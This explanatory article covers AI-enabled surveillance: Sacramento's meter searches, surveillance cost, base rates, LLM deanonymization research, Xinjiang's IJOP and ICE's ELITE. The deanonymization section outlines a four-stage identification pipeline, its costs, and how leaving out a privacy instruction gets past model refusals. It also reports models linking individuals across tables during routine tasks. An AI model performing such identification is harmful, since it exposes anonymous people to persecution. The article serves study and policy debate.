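# AI systems with broad access to personal data: surveillance, automated decisions and the rules that could limit them

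## What changes when a machine can read everyone's records

Automated surveillance is the use of software to search records about large numbers of people, draw conclusions from them and sometimes act on those conclusions. Most of the records are ordinary, such as tax returns, benefit claims, card payments, phone locations, photographs of number plates and messages. Different offices and companies collected them for their own reasons, and for a long time most went unread because it meant paying clerks to read them. Databases made it cheap to search for a name or a number, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do the same for searches by meaning, for example to find who complained about whom, who sounds desperate or who seems to be planning something.

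The worry about such systems concerns three things: bulk access, inference and autonomy. Bulk access is the permission or ability to query records on a large part of a population, not only on people already under suspicion. Inference is the ability to draw conclusions from unstructured data, meaning text, speech and images. Autonomy is the ability to act on a conclusion without a person's approval. A system can have one of these without the others, and each adds a different kind of harm, though people often refer to all three as "AI".

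### One city's electricity meters

Sacramento's municipal utility has 650,000 customers, and its smart meters record each household's electricity use hour by hour. For more than a decade, police asked the utility several times a year to search all of those customers' records for heavy use and for hourly patterns that might suggest indoor cannabis growing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented three petitioners against the programme, counts more than 33,000 tips that the utility passed to police. The method, a monthly usage threshold plus human analysts, was simple by today's standards.

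Bulk access alone did the damage here. Police with a suspect can ask for that suspect's electricity bill. Police with the whole database can start from a pattern and work back to names, so every customer is a candidate. The analysts admitted that a large house, air conditioning or a heat pump could explain high use. The threshold fell anyway, from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, and one analyst conceded having used 3,500 at home the month before. One tip sent sheriff's deputies to the door of a man who, as EFF tells it, had never grown cannabis and used more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. They demanded to search his home and threatened him with arrest when he refused. A California court eventually ordered the programme to stop. It held that regular requests for everyone's data in whole zip codes, with no report of a crime, were not an investigation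 and broke a state privacy statute. (It dismissed a separate claim under the state constitution.)

Hourly readings already show when people sleep, shower and are away, but an analyst has to look, and the Sacramento analysts were looking for one thing. If the utility instead gave a language model the readings together with its customer emails and call centre notes, the model might well find a mention of the spinal injury and drop the tip, which would have spared that man a visit. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes about the question the police asked, but it also makes many other questions worth asking. It could use the same material, with no extra work, to list every customer who has a serious illness, a new baby or trouble paying.

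Sacramento's system was not autonomous, since an analyst sent each tip and an officer decided whether to knock. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as search, files or accounts. It could query the meters, read the call notes, write the accusatory letter and open a police file for every household above the threshold in a single night. This would mostly add speed and volume, but it would also remove any point at which a person might consider an innocent explanation, such as a heat pump. Human review has some value, although the Sacramento deputies had the chance to consider other explanations and still threatened an innocent man.

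None of the three ingredients requires artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Bulk access depends on permissions, current language models already summarise and sort text, and a very simple program can send a letter. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) argues that existing models would be enough to combine and analyse intelligence from many sources in real time, so whether a country has pervasive surveillance now depends on policy and budgets rather than on how fast AI develops. His evidence is partly interviews with police, intelligence and industry figures, and such systems could vary a lot in how well they work. The weaker claim, that nobody has to wait for a breakthrough, is hard to dispute after Sacramento, where a threshold was enough.

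### The argument from cost

One reason to think automated surveillance poses a distinct risk is its price. Still, its critics could be describing an old problem with new software, since police have long kept files.

In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Jones*, a case about a GPS tracker that police had attached to a suspect's car and monitored for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a concurring opinion that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following somebody for a month took a team of agents and several vehicles, so police rarely did it. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated the cost of different surveillance methods from the number of agents each one requires, how long it occupies them, and the price of an FBI agent's time, which it put at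 about $50 an hour including benefits.

| Method of tracking one person | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 |
| Covert tail with five cars | $275 | $275 |
| Radio beeper, with one car following | $113 | $105 |
| GPS device on the car | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone location bought from the carrier | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

Over the full 28 days, the five cars cost $184,800 and the GPS device $240. Nearly all of the difference is labour. A beeper still needs two agents in a car for as long as the tracking lasts, so it saves little, whereas a GPS device needs two agents for two hours, to fit and remove it. Bankston and Soltani also compare the number of agents needed. The FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use when the Court ruled. Covertly tailing 3,000 people, with five agents each, would have taken 15,000 agents, more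 than the 13,785 the Bureau had.

They argue that the expense of surveillance once worked as an unwritten right, because the law did not need to forbid what nobody could afford. When the expense disappears, people lose that protection unless courts or legislatures replace it. They propose that American courts adopt a rule of thumb that using a new technique intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less.

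The obvious objection is that this punishes the police for being efficient. A cheap way to find a suspect is also a cheap way to find a missing child, and in a 1983 case about beepers the Supreme Court refused to treat efficiency as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome better policing but object to a radical jump in police power with no new legal check. They concede that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Their answer is reasonable, but it leaves open which check should replace the high cost that once limited surveillance, and a fall in cost does not by itself show that a given search is wrong.

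The estimates are rough and old, and they leave out the price of the equipment and the cost of reviewing the data afterwards. The second omission matters more now than it did in 2014. A month of one car's movements was cheap to collect, but a person still had to review it. In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) separates surveillance, which records where people go and whom they contact, from spying, which means listening to what they say. The internet made surveillance cheap years ago. Spying stayed expensive because a person had to listen to each conversation and make sense of it, and Schneier expects AI that can summarise and sort millions of conversations to end that. Ball, who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency (NSA), recalls that the agency wanted to collect everything but could not analyse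 all that it had.

### The argument from inference

Most records are dull on their own, and the trouble starts when somebody combines them. Schneier gives the example of using phone locations alone to find every pair of phones that moved towards each other, switched off, then came back on an hour later while moving apart. Each phone's record is unremarkable, but the pair suggests a secret meeting. Purchases that mean nothing separately can likewise be combined into a list of everyone who bought all the ingredients for a pressure-cooker bomb in the past year. Because companies keep the data, these searches can also cover past months when nobody was under suspicion.

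Conversations allow further inferences. Schneier suggests that one could map an organisation by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people and tracing how those people pass them on, or find someone's confidants by looking at whom they tell secrets to. Leaving out names offers little protection. Ball points out that logging in to a delivery service once with an otherwise anonymous social media account can be enough to identify its owner, and language models can now do some of this matching from the text of posts alone.

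How far intelligence agencies already use AI to read personal records is uncertain. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which concentrates on the United Kingdom, concludes that agencies appear to use AI on bulk public and private data to gauge sentiment, map relationships and predict movements. This conclusion is tentative because the campaign group had to infer it from leaked documents, procurement requests and guarded public statements.

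In *Commonwealth v. Augustine* and *Carpenter v. United States*, courts required a warrant before police could follow someone's phone location over a long period, accepting that a long enough series of harmless facts can reveal more than the facts do separately. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Gideon Epstein, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, cites both cases in answer to police forces' claim that people in public places have no privacy to lose. That claim is a version of the argument that joining records gives nobody any information they did not already have a right to see.

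A stronger objection to the argument from inference is that joining records also does a lot of good. Epidemiologists who match vaccination registers with hospital admissions can detect side effects too rare for any single hospital to notice. Banks catch thieves by comparing each card payment with the customer's past spending, and a benefits office that checks claims against payroll data can find both fraud and people who are missing money they are owed. An argument that would forbid all of these uses goes too far. But the uses differ in what people do with the results. Epidemiologists want a rate, so they need no names in the result and do nothing to any particular patient. Banks do act on individuals, usually by asking them to confirm a payment. A search for dissidents works the same way technically but produces a list of people to arrest. The argument therefore supports limits on the purpose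 of a search much better than it supports a ban on joining data, and even Epstein accepts that some police tools have valid uses under proper guardrails.

### The argument from staffing

Large-scale repression used to need many people to open letters, follow suspects, type up reports and make arrests, and any of them could refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) makes this dependence central to its account of how a small group might seize power. Anyone who has tried to take or hold power illegitimately has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and AI systems that could do their work would remove that check. The same reasoning also applies to surveillance. Epstein argues that in the United States today, the number of people the government employs no longer limits how many it can watch.

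Ball describes a hypothetical scenario in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas, each with months of posting history, which earn the trust of protest organisers and join their private message groups. This matters to the staffing argument because each persona does a job that would otherwise take an undercover officer, who has a conscience and might have a relative at the protest. The NSA also relied on people, and the public learned how much it collected because Snowden, who had access, decided to tell them.

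This argument has two weaknesses. Surveillance is only part of repression, and the rest still requires people. A government that identifies 50,000 protesters overnight needs officers to detain them and somewhere to put them, and the officers can still refuse. Staff are also a less reliable check than the argument supposes. Sacramento's programme had people at every stage, some of whom knew that the threshold caught ordinary households, and it ran for more than a decade until outsiders went to court. One analyst marked a home as suspicious with a note that gave its usage and the word "Asian". People seem more likely to refuse an order to shoot than to refuse spreadsheet work, which makes up most surveillance. The staffing argument is therefore strongest for extreme and plainly illegal orders, and rather weak for routine administration.

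Supporters of police databases propose record-keeping as a safeguard that doesn't depend on officers' consciences. Officers must give a reason for each query, and the system logs it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that such logs record abuse after it has happened and do little to stop it, and cites officers investigated and prosecuted for using location databases to stalk former partners. The objection is fair when nobody reads the logs. An AI model could check every query, provided that somebody outside the police force has the authority to run it.

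### Why most flags can be wrong

The arguments from cost, inference and staffing all depend on the system working. Ball observes that most critics of mass surveillance have instead assumed that it fails and that its failures hurt innocent people. Whether it fails depends less on the quality of the software than most people expect.

Two measures describe the performance of any system that picks people out. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds. A detector can have excellent recall and dreadful precision, and the usual cause is a low base rate, which is the share of the population that really has the feature in question. Write *p* for the base rate, *s* for the detection rate (the chance that the system flags a true case, which is the same thing as recall) and *f* for the false-positive rate (the chance that it flags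 someone who is not a true case). In a population of *N* people there are *N·p* true cases, of which the system flags *s·N·p*. It also flags *f·N·(1 − p)* of everybody else. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and *N* cancels:

precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose 1 in 10,000 people in a population of 200 million is a true target, and a detector flags 99% of targets (*s*) and 1% of everyone else (*f*). A vendor could call it 99% accurate. The detector flags 19,800 of the 20,000 targets, but also about 2 million of the 199,980,000 people who are not targets. Its precision is 19,800 divided by roughly 2,020,000, or about 1%, which means about a hundred wrong flags for every correct one.

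At this base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000, for precision to reach even one half. A higher base rate raises precision without any improvement to the detector. If 5% of the claims in a benefits category are fraudulent, the same detector reaches a precision of about 84%. This is much of the reason fraud detection can work tolerably well while a search for terrorists in the general population does not. It also explains the effect of Sacramento's decision to lower its threshold, since a lower threshold flags a few more growers and, if growers are rare, far more people who just have big houses.

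A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If the 2 million flags go through another such test with the same error rates, about 19,600 correct flags remain beside 20,000 false ones, so precision rises from 1% to nearly 50%. Independence is hard to achieve because a second model that reads the same misleading record will tend to make the same mistake. A person who telephones the household may learn about the spinal injury, but at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani put on an agent's time, spending one hour on each of the original flags would cost about $100 million and occupy nearly 780 agents for a year. An agency that will not pay for that can raise the threshold and miss more of its targets, or let the system act on unchecked flags.

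## An experiment in identifying anonymous people online

Re-identification means working out who is behind a record or account that carries no real name. Computer scientists have long known that it takes little information. Latanya Sweeney found that a zip code, a birth date and a gender together single out 87% of Americans. Yet most people who post online under made-up names have stayed anonymous, because identifying one of them could take an investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have removed that protection. The experiment isolates inference from the other two ingredients of automated surveillance, access and action, because the posts were public and the system only returned a name.

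An earlier experiment had covered half of the task. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess eight attributes, including age, location and income. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. In one example, a person complains about getting stuck on the way to work waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that they live in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The researchers set the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, so the score measures agreement with a careful human reader. The experiment also tested only the guessing of attributes, which is still some way short of identifying someone by name.

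### Getting the right answers without exposing anyone

Researchers can measure how well an attack on anonymity works only if they know who the targets are, but then the targets are not anonymous. Lermen and colleagues worked around this problem in two ways.

First, the researchers collected accounts whose owners had openly linked them to their real names, and had a language model remove any detail that would lead straight to the owner if someone searched for it. The model deleted the owners' names, personal web addresses, usernames and code repositories, and replaced the names of unusual projects with generic descriptions. It kept employers, universities, hobbies, colleagues' names and local cafés, because searching for one of these would not lead straight to the owner.

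In their other method, they split a Reddit user's history in two and treated the halves as separate accounts. They divided some histories by community and others by date, with a one-year gap so that the user would not be discussing the same news in both halves. This let them know the correct match for certain without learning anyone's name.

### An agent with a search engine

In the simplest test, the researchers gave an AI agent that could search the web a summary of each stripped profile and asked it who the person was. The targets were 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. It gave a wrong name for 25 and declined to guess the rest, so 90% of its guesses were correct. The test cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

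It did worse on two small groups of Reddit users. Among 25 academics, it named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly. Among 36 people who had asked for advice on software careers, it named 1 wrongly and only 9 correctly, probably because many of them wrote about their profession without mentioning an employer or a project.

All of these people had given their names somewhere. For a test on people whose names had been withheld, the researchers used interviews that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their work, and Anthropic had redacted some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had already used a model to match 6 of the 24 transcripts that seemed to describe published research to specific publications, for less than $0.50 and about four minutes each. Some were dissertations,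 which have a single author. Li checked each match by hand and rejected a seventh that the model had rated as highly confident.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It proposed names for 11 and refused or abstained on the other 22. The team accepted 9 of the names after comparing the transcripts with the scientists' public profiles. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, ran another agent on the same interviews and confirmed 6 matches, though they could not tell whether these were the same 6 that Li identified. That is the closest thing to a replication so far, but it is imperfect because each team judged its own matches and none reports confirmation from an interviewee. Still, the matches rest on details of method, timing and team that would rarely coincide by chance.

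Being identified could hurt these scientists. Some had admitted doubting their technical skills or had criticised colleagues, and others described uses of AI that might break a journal's rules. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description and, as of early January 2026, had taken no further action. The consent may well have been valid, but participants could hardly have guessed how cheap the matching would be.

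### From film ratings to ordinary prose

*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes the best-known earlier attack of this kind. Netflix had published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov asked how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. They scored every record by how well its ratings and dates matched the known ones, gave more weight to obscure films, and accepted the best match only if it scored well above the second best. Eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough.

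The attack worked because tastes vary so much that hardly any two subscribers have similar records. But it needed structured data, in which both sources list the same films with star ratings and dates. A forum post about a commute or a bad manager has no such fields to compare, so someone had to read it.

Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack on random pools of 1,000 subscribers, using AI agents that had only general instructions in plain English. Given two ratings with errors added, an agent built on GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, against 56.0% for the old formula. This gap slightly overstates the agent's advantage, because the formula reached 60.2% when the researchers let it tolerate date errors as large as the ones they had added. With eight ratings, both methods found the right record around 99% of the time. With only two, an agent built on Claude 4.5 did slightly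 worse than the formula. On tidy data, the benefit of using a language model is mostly that it saves the work of designing an attack.

### Which step does the work

Lermen and colleagues built a four-stage system for identifying people from messy data and measured what each stage contributes. In their main test, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for each owner's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News.

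In the first stage, *extract*, a language model reduces each person's posts to a short profile. The *search* stage converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the 100 closest accounts. In the *reason* stage, a cheap model selects the likeliest of these or selects none, and a stronger model compares the chosen pair in detail. The last stage, *calibrate*, gives each match a confidence score, so an attacker can discard matches below a chosen level.

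With that last stage, the researchers could measure recall at a fixed precision, such as 99%. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix formula to 332 professional attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix formula | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Extract, search and reason | 54.2% | 45.1% |

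The formula is a weak baseline because its designers never meant it for forum posts. Comparing the second and third rows is more informative. Search alone finds people who resemble the target, and there may be dozens of Python programmers in Denver with an interest in chess. A model that reads two profiles side by side can detect that one of those programmers graduated in the wrong year. When few mistakes can be tolerated, this step raises the yield tenfold. The exact figure is less certain than the table suggests, because the paper's separate analysis of pool sizes gives 33.0% for the same pool and precision.

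The system did poorly when people had written little that was distinctive. In another test, the researchers tried to match 9,781 Reddit users' posts in the site's main film community to their posts in smaller ones, using only the films each person had discussed. Recall at 99% precision was 2.8%. Nearly half of these users had mentioned just one film in both places. Among the few who had mentioned ten or more, recall rose to 17%. When the researchers instead split users' histories by date and let the models use everything in hundreds of comments, recall reached 38% in a pool of 10,000 accounts. The amount and variety of a person's writing seem to matter more than which site they wrote it on.

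### The price of a million profiles

At $1 to $4 per profile, running the web-searching agent on a million profiles would cost $1 million to $4 million. Hiring investigators at Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour would cost $50 million, even if each profile took only an hour. The investigators would cost at least twelve times as much as the agent, which exceeds the tenfold difference in Bankston and Soltani's rule of thumb.

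If the Hacker News results held for the whole million, the agent would name about 669,000 people correctly and 74,000 wrongly. If the results from the Reddit career group held instead, it would name about 250,000 correctly and 28,000 wrongly. Both estimates assume that all million people have written as much as the users in the experiment and have left a trace under their real names for the agent to find. They also assume that AI companies would not notice the traffic and cut it off. The price covers running the agent, but not collecting the posts or checking the answers. Spending an hour checking each of the 743,000 names in the first case would add about $37 million. A careful newspaper would have to pay for that checking, but a government looking for critics or a fraudster looking for victims might accept tens of thousands of mistakes.

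### Larger crowds and missing targets

The tests were easier than real life in at least three respects, and Lermen and colleagues examine two of them with numbers.

The method's success depends partly on the number of candidate accounts. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, dropping by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in the pool. Extrapolating this trend gives about 45% for a million accounts and 27% for 100 million. The second estimate assumes a pool more than a thousand times larger than any tested, but nothing in the measured range suggests a sudden collapse.

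The second is that in most of the tests, every target was in the pool. An actual attacker would often be looking for somebody who isn't there, and any name the system then returns is wrong. This is the base-rate problem again, with the share of targets who have a match as the base rate. To study it, the researchers took the test that split users by date and added 5,000 accounts that had no match. They estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the attack would still find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

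That estimate is less reliable than the others. The attack may be as precise as the researchers think, but nobody has tested it on enough people to know. Among a million such accounts, 100 would have a match and the attack would find 9 of them, so 90% precision allows only one wrong name among the other 999,900. A test with 5,000 unmatched accounts is too small to measure an error rate that low. Even if the attack named none of them, the true error rate could be as high as about 6 in 10,000, which would produce about 600 wrong names among the million accounts, alongside the 9 right ones.

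The choice of targets may also have made identification easier. People who link a forum account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, and they probably mention an employer or a home town more freely than a whistleblower would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that their recall figures may be too high for ordinary users. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to ordinary users, because a well-calibrated attacker who sees too little evidence will abstain.

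This is plausible for the four-stage system, where an attacker can demand more confidence. It is less convincing for the web-searching agent, which has no such setting. Five of the agent's 18 guesses about the Reddit academics were wrong, compared with one in ten on Hacker News, though 18 guesses are too few for a firm conclusion. Precision would also fall if the agent named the wrong person equally often but the right person less often. It named the wrong person for about 7% of the Hacker News profiles. If it did the same for a more guarded group and correctly named only 10% of them, more than two in five of its answers would be false. So the experiment shows that people who write a lot and take no precautions are now cheap to identify. For careful people, its results are closer to an upper limit on how well these methods work, at least with the 2025 models it used.

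### Hiding the style or hiding the facts

The obvious defence is to rewrite the text before posting it. Whether this works seems to depend on what the attacker is matching.

Some attacks identify authors by their writing style. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that compares news articles by measurable habits, such as sentence length, punctuation and how often a word appears only once, and uses a language model to weigh the results. Given one suspected author and 500 samples of that person's work, the agent scored 0.827 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while simply comparing embeddings scored 0.5. It did much worse with no suspect. Its top three suggestions included the true author for 15.6% of articles when it could use a database of journalists that the researchers had built in advance,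 and it never succeeded without the database.

This agent also explains which habits revealed the author, and a second model can use the explanation to rewrite the article. These rewrites cut the top-three rate from 15.6% to 1.2% and the score for a known suspect to 0.561, close to chance, while ordinary paraphrasing helped less.

Rewriting text failed to hide people's identities in a different setting. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied services that pass a customer's questions to a chatbot company without revealing who asked. They tested whether the company could recognise former customers by comparing embeddings (numerical representations) of their old and new conversations. When the attack was set to wrongly recognise 10% of strangers, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of people using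 coding assistants and for up to 10% of general chatbot users. The first group had only about 30 people. In the second, if strangers were as common as former customers, at least half of the people the attack named would be misidentified. Rewriting tools, including one that replaced names with placeholders and removed quirks such as emoji and odd capitals, made almost no difference to either result.

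The likely explanation is that rewriting changes how people say things but not what they talk about. A programmer who keeps asking about the same unusual database is recognisable however the questions are worded. Staab and colleagues found something similar in 2023, when they ran the Reddit comments in their dataset through a commercial tool that deleted every place name it could detect. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, so it could still locate most of the writers. To avoid being identified by content, a writer would have to omit or falsify the revealing facts, but people on a forum for a rare illness post to discuss those facts.

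AI companies could instead make their models refuse. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small invented tables, one with names and one without, in which exactly one person appeared in both. When asked only for routine business analysis, Claude 4.5 linked that person across the tables in 77% of cases and GPT-5 did so in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to 7% and zero, with a modest loss of useful work. When the user asked for a particular person, the same instruction also stopped nearly all linking, but Claude 4.5 then completed fewer than half of its tasks, down from 99%. The instruction is a sensible precaution for a company that wants to avoid identifying its customers by accident, but it does not stop an operator who wants the names and leaves it out.

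Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably block deliberate attempts to identify people, because each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. They suggest that websites limit bulk downloads and watch for automated copying. This would make the task harder for an outsider who has to gather 89,000 profiles before starting, but it would not stop the website itself or a government agency that already holds the records.

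## Police systems that pick people out of pooled data, in Xinjiang and in US immigration enforcement

Police and immigration agencies rarely need to collect records on a whole population, because hospitals, power companies, tax offices and registries already hold them. Data pooling means joining records that different bodies collected for different purposes so that they can be searched together. The police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, both use software that pools records, picks out people or places and shows officers where to go. The software works in a similar way in both countries, but the consequences for the people it picks out are very different.

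### What went into the Xinjiang platform

In late 2016 the Chinese government began detaining Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang on a large scale, in what it calls a campaign against violent terrorism. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million of the region's about 13 million Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps. Police ran much of their surveillance in the region through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a central system that sends instructions to a phone app.

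Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. Without a password they could not log in or query the central servers, but they could read the source code and recreate many of the screens. They therefore had good evidence of what officials had to collect and do, but only weak evidence of how the central system chose its targets.

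Officials entered some of the data by hand during home visits and street checks, including people's height to the centimetre, blood type, car colour, religious and political status, bank accounts and relatives. Cameras and checkpoints recorded people's movements, wifi sniffers logged the identifying codes of nearby phones, and petrol stations made drivers swipe an identity card before filling up. The platform also drew on electricity use and package deliveries. It linked the records using each person's identity card number.

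The app's source code lists 36 types of person for officials to watch. They include unofficial imams and people who had gone on the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, as well as anyone who had stopped using a smartphone, had more children than the rules allowed, or avoided the neighbours and seldom used the front door. Officials also had to record whether someone used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp and Skype. The platform also flagged people whose relatives had gone abroad or had just got a new phone number.

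Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seems to consist of simple conditional rules, such as one that calls for an investigation if the person driving a car is not its registered owner. The app did use commercial facial recognition to compare faces with identity photographs, and the central system may contain more advanced analysis that no outsider has seen. But the rules alone could produce an enormous number of flags, because ordinary people lend cars, change phones and travel. Because attackers are extremely rare in any population, nearly everyone the rules flag will be harmless.

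### What officers had to do with a flag

Officers received flags on their phones as "investigative missions". The electricity mission closely resembles Sacramento's programme. The officer saw the household's meter reading and the dates of unusual use, then investigated and chose an explanation from a menu (new appliances, building work, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic purpose, or no explanation). The officer also recorded whether the police should investigate further, and why.

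This form provided better for innocent explanations than Sacramento's procedure did, but in practice an explanation might not help. Inzhu, a woman living outside China, told Human Rights Watch that officials found WhatsApp on her husband's phone during one of his trips back to Xinjiang. He told them that phones sold abroad came with the app installed, and they asked for a receipt, which she sent. Shortly afterwards the authorities took him to a camp, and as far as Human Rights Watch could establish, he was still there in 2019.

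The app also monitored the officers who used it. It logged their location whenever they submitted information and scored them on the tasks they completed, and their superiors could follow the results. Failure was dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the campaign's organisers also detained officials they thought disloyal. One official described colleagues whose eyes were "so tired and reddened" from keeping up with the platform. Since 2014, the authorities had also sent 200,000 staff from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit people's homes.

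This complicates the staffing argument that repression becomes easier once machines replace people who might refuse. The authorities in Xinjiang still needed a huge workforce, but the app made those workers much easier to supervise. An official who quietly skipped a visit to a neighbour risked a low score and a superior's attention.

### One week in June 2017

Figures for what happened to flagged people come from the China Cables, secret Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) obtained. James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents, found that they matched every official template he had seen. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019), and denied that Xinjiang had any detention camps.

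Some of the documents are bulletins listing the results of searches. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) counts 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card. Its *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas.

The Command's *Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang, where the platform gave local authorities the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people between 19 and 25 June 2017. The bulletin records how the authorities responded.

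| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Unaccounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

The last row is the total minus the other categories. This remainder may reflect a mistake in the document or its translation, because the subtotals for the four prefectures do not add up to 24,412 either.

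The bulletin has no category for people officials checked and cleared. Officials interned or criminally detained 89% of the 18,485 people they dealt with that week, and put the rest under surveillance. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that the authorities judged that almost everyone the system identified was worthy of detention or internment. That conclusion holds if the count includes the 5,508 people officials could not yet detain, which brings the share to 90%.

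Chinese authorities have claimed that their systems target terrorists "with precision". Precision that week was close to 100% if every flag an officer upheld counts as correct. But the officers had no independent standard for rejecting a flag, so the figure measures how closely they followed the platform and would be much the same if every flagged person were innocent.

The Command's instructions made it even harder to clear anyone. They described people who were difficult to check as "risks within risks", so being unable to complete a check increased suspicion. Officials had to enter unreliable people back into the platform for monitoring, and people with several flags received harsher treatment. Public officials had the clearest way out, because they could write a guarantee with their employer if the check found no problem.

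Local authorities had some discretion over the penalty. Hotan prefecture criminally detained 542 of its 3,282 flagged people, while Kashgar criminally detained none of its 16,354 and sent most of them to the camps. The two prefectures may have had different kinds of suspects, but the gap is so wide that local policy probably mattered too.

All of this predates modern language models, and evidence about their use in Chinese policing is thinner. OpenAI (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a ChatGPT user with apparent links to a Chinese government body who asked for help writing a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to give warning of journeys by Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. The request does not show that anyone built the system. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (2025), in *The party's AI*, reports that Chinese institutions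 are developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor public opinion. Such models could do much of the reading that wore out officials in 2017, and could also flag people based on what they write to each other.

### ELITE and its address score

ICE uses a tool called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), made by the US data analytics company Palantir. 404 Media's *'ELITE'* gave the first detailed account of it in January 2026. An officer selects a potential deportation target on a map to open that person's file. According to IBTimes UK, the file contains a photograph, date of birth, immigration registration number and last known address. It also gives a score from 0 to 100 for how reliable the address is. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* names the Department of Health and Human Services as one source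 behind the score.

ELITE is one of several Palantir products. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) describes a separate $30 million contract through 2027 for ImmigrationOS, a platform meant to "track immigrants' movements". IBTimes UK reports that the ELITE contract is worth a further $29.9 million.

The score differs from a flag in Xinjiang because it estimates whether a person lives at an address, not whether that person is dangerous or deportable. Finding the current address of someone with a final deportation order is an ordinary task for any country's immigration agency, and a reliable score could spare other households a mistaken visit.

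The government's description of ELITE is narrower than the one in press reports. US law requires federal agencies to publish an inventory of their uses of AI, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, included ELITE in its inventory for 2025. According to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, commercial language models extract addresses from the often messy text of criminal records and warrants, and officers review the leads before acting on them. DHS lists the tool as in use since June 2025.

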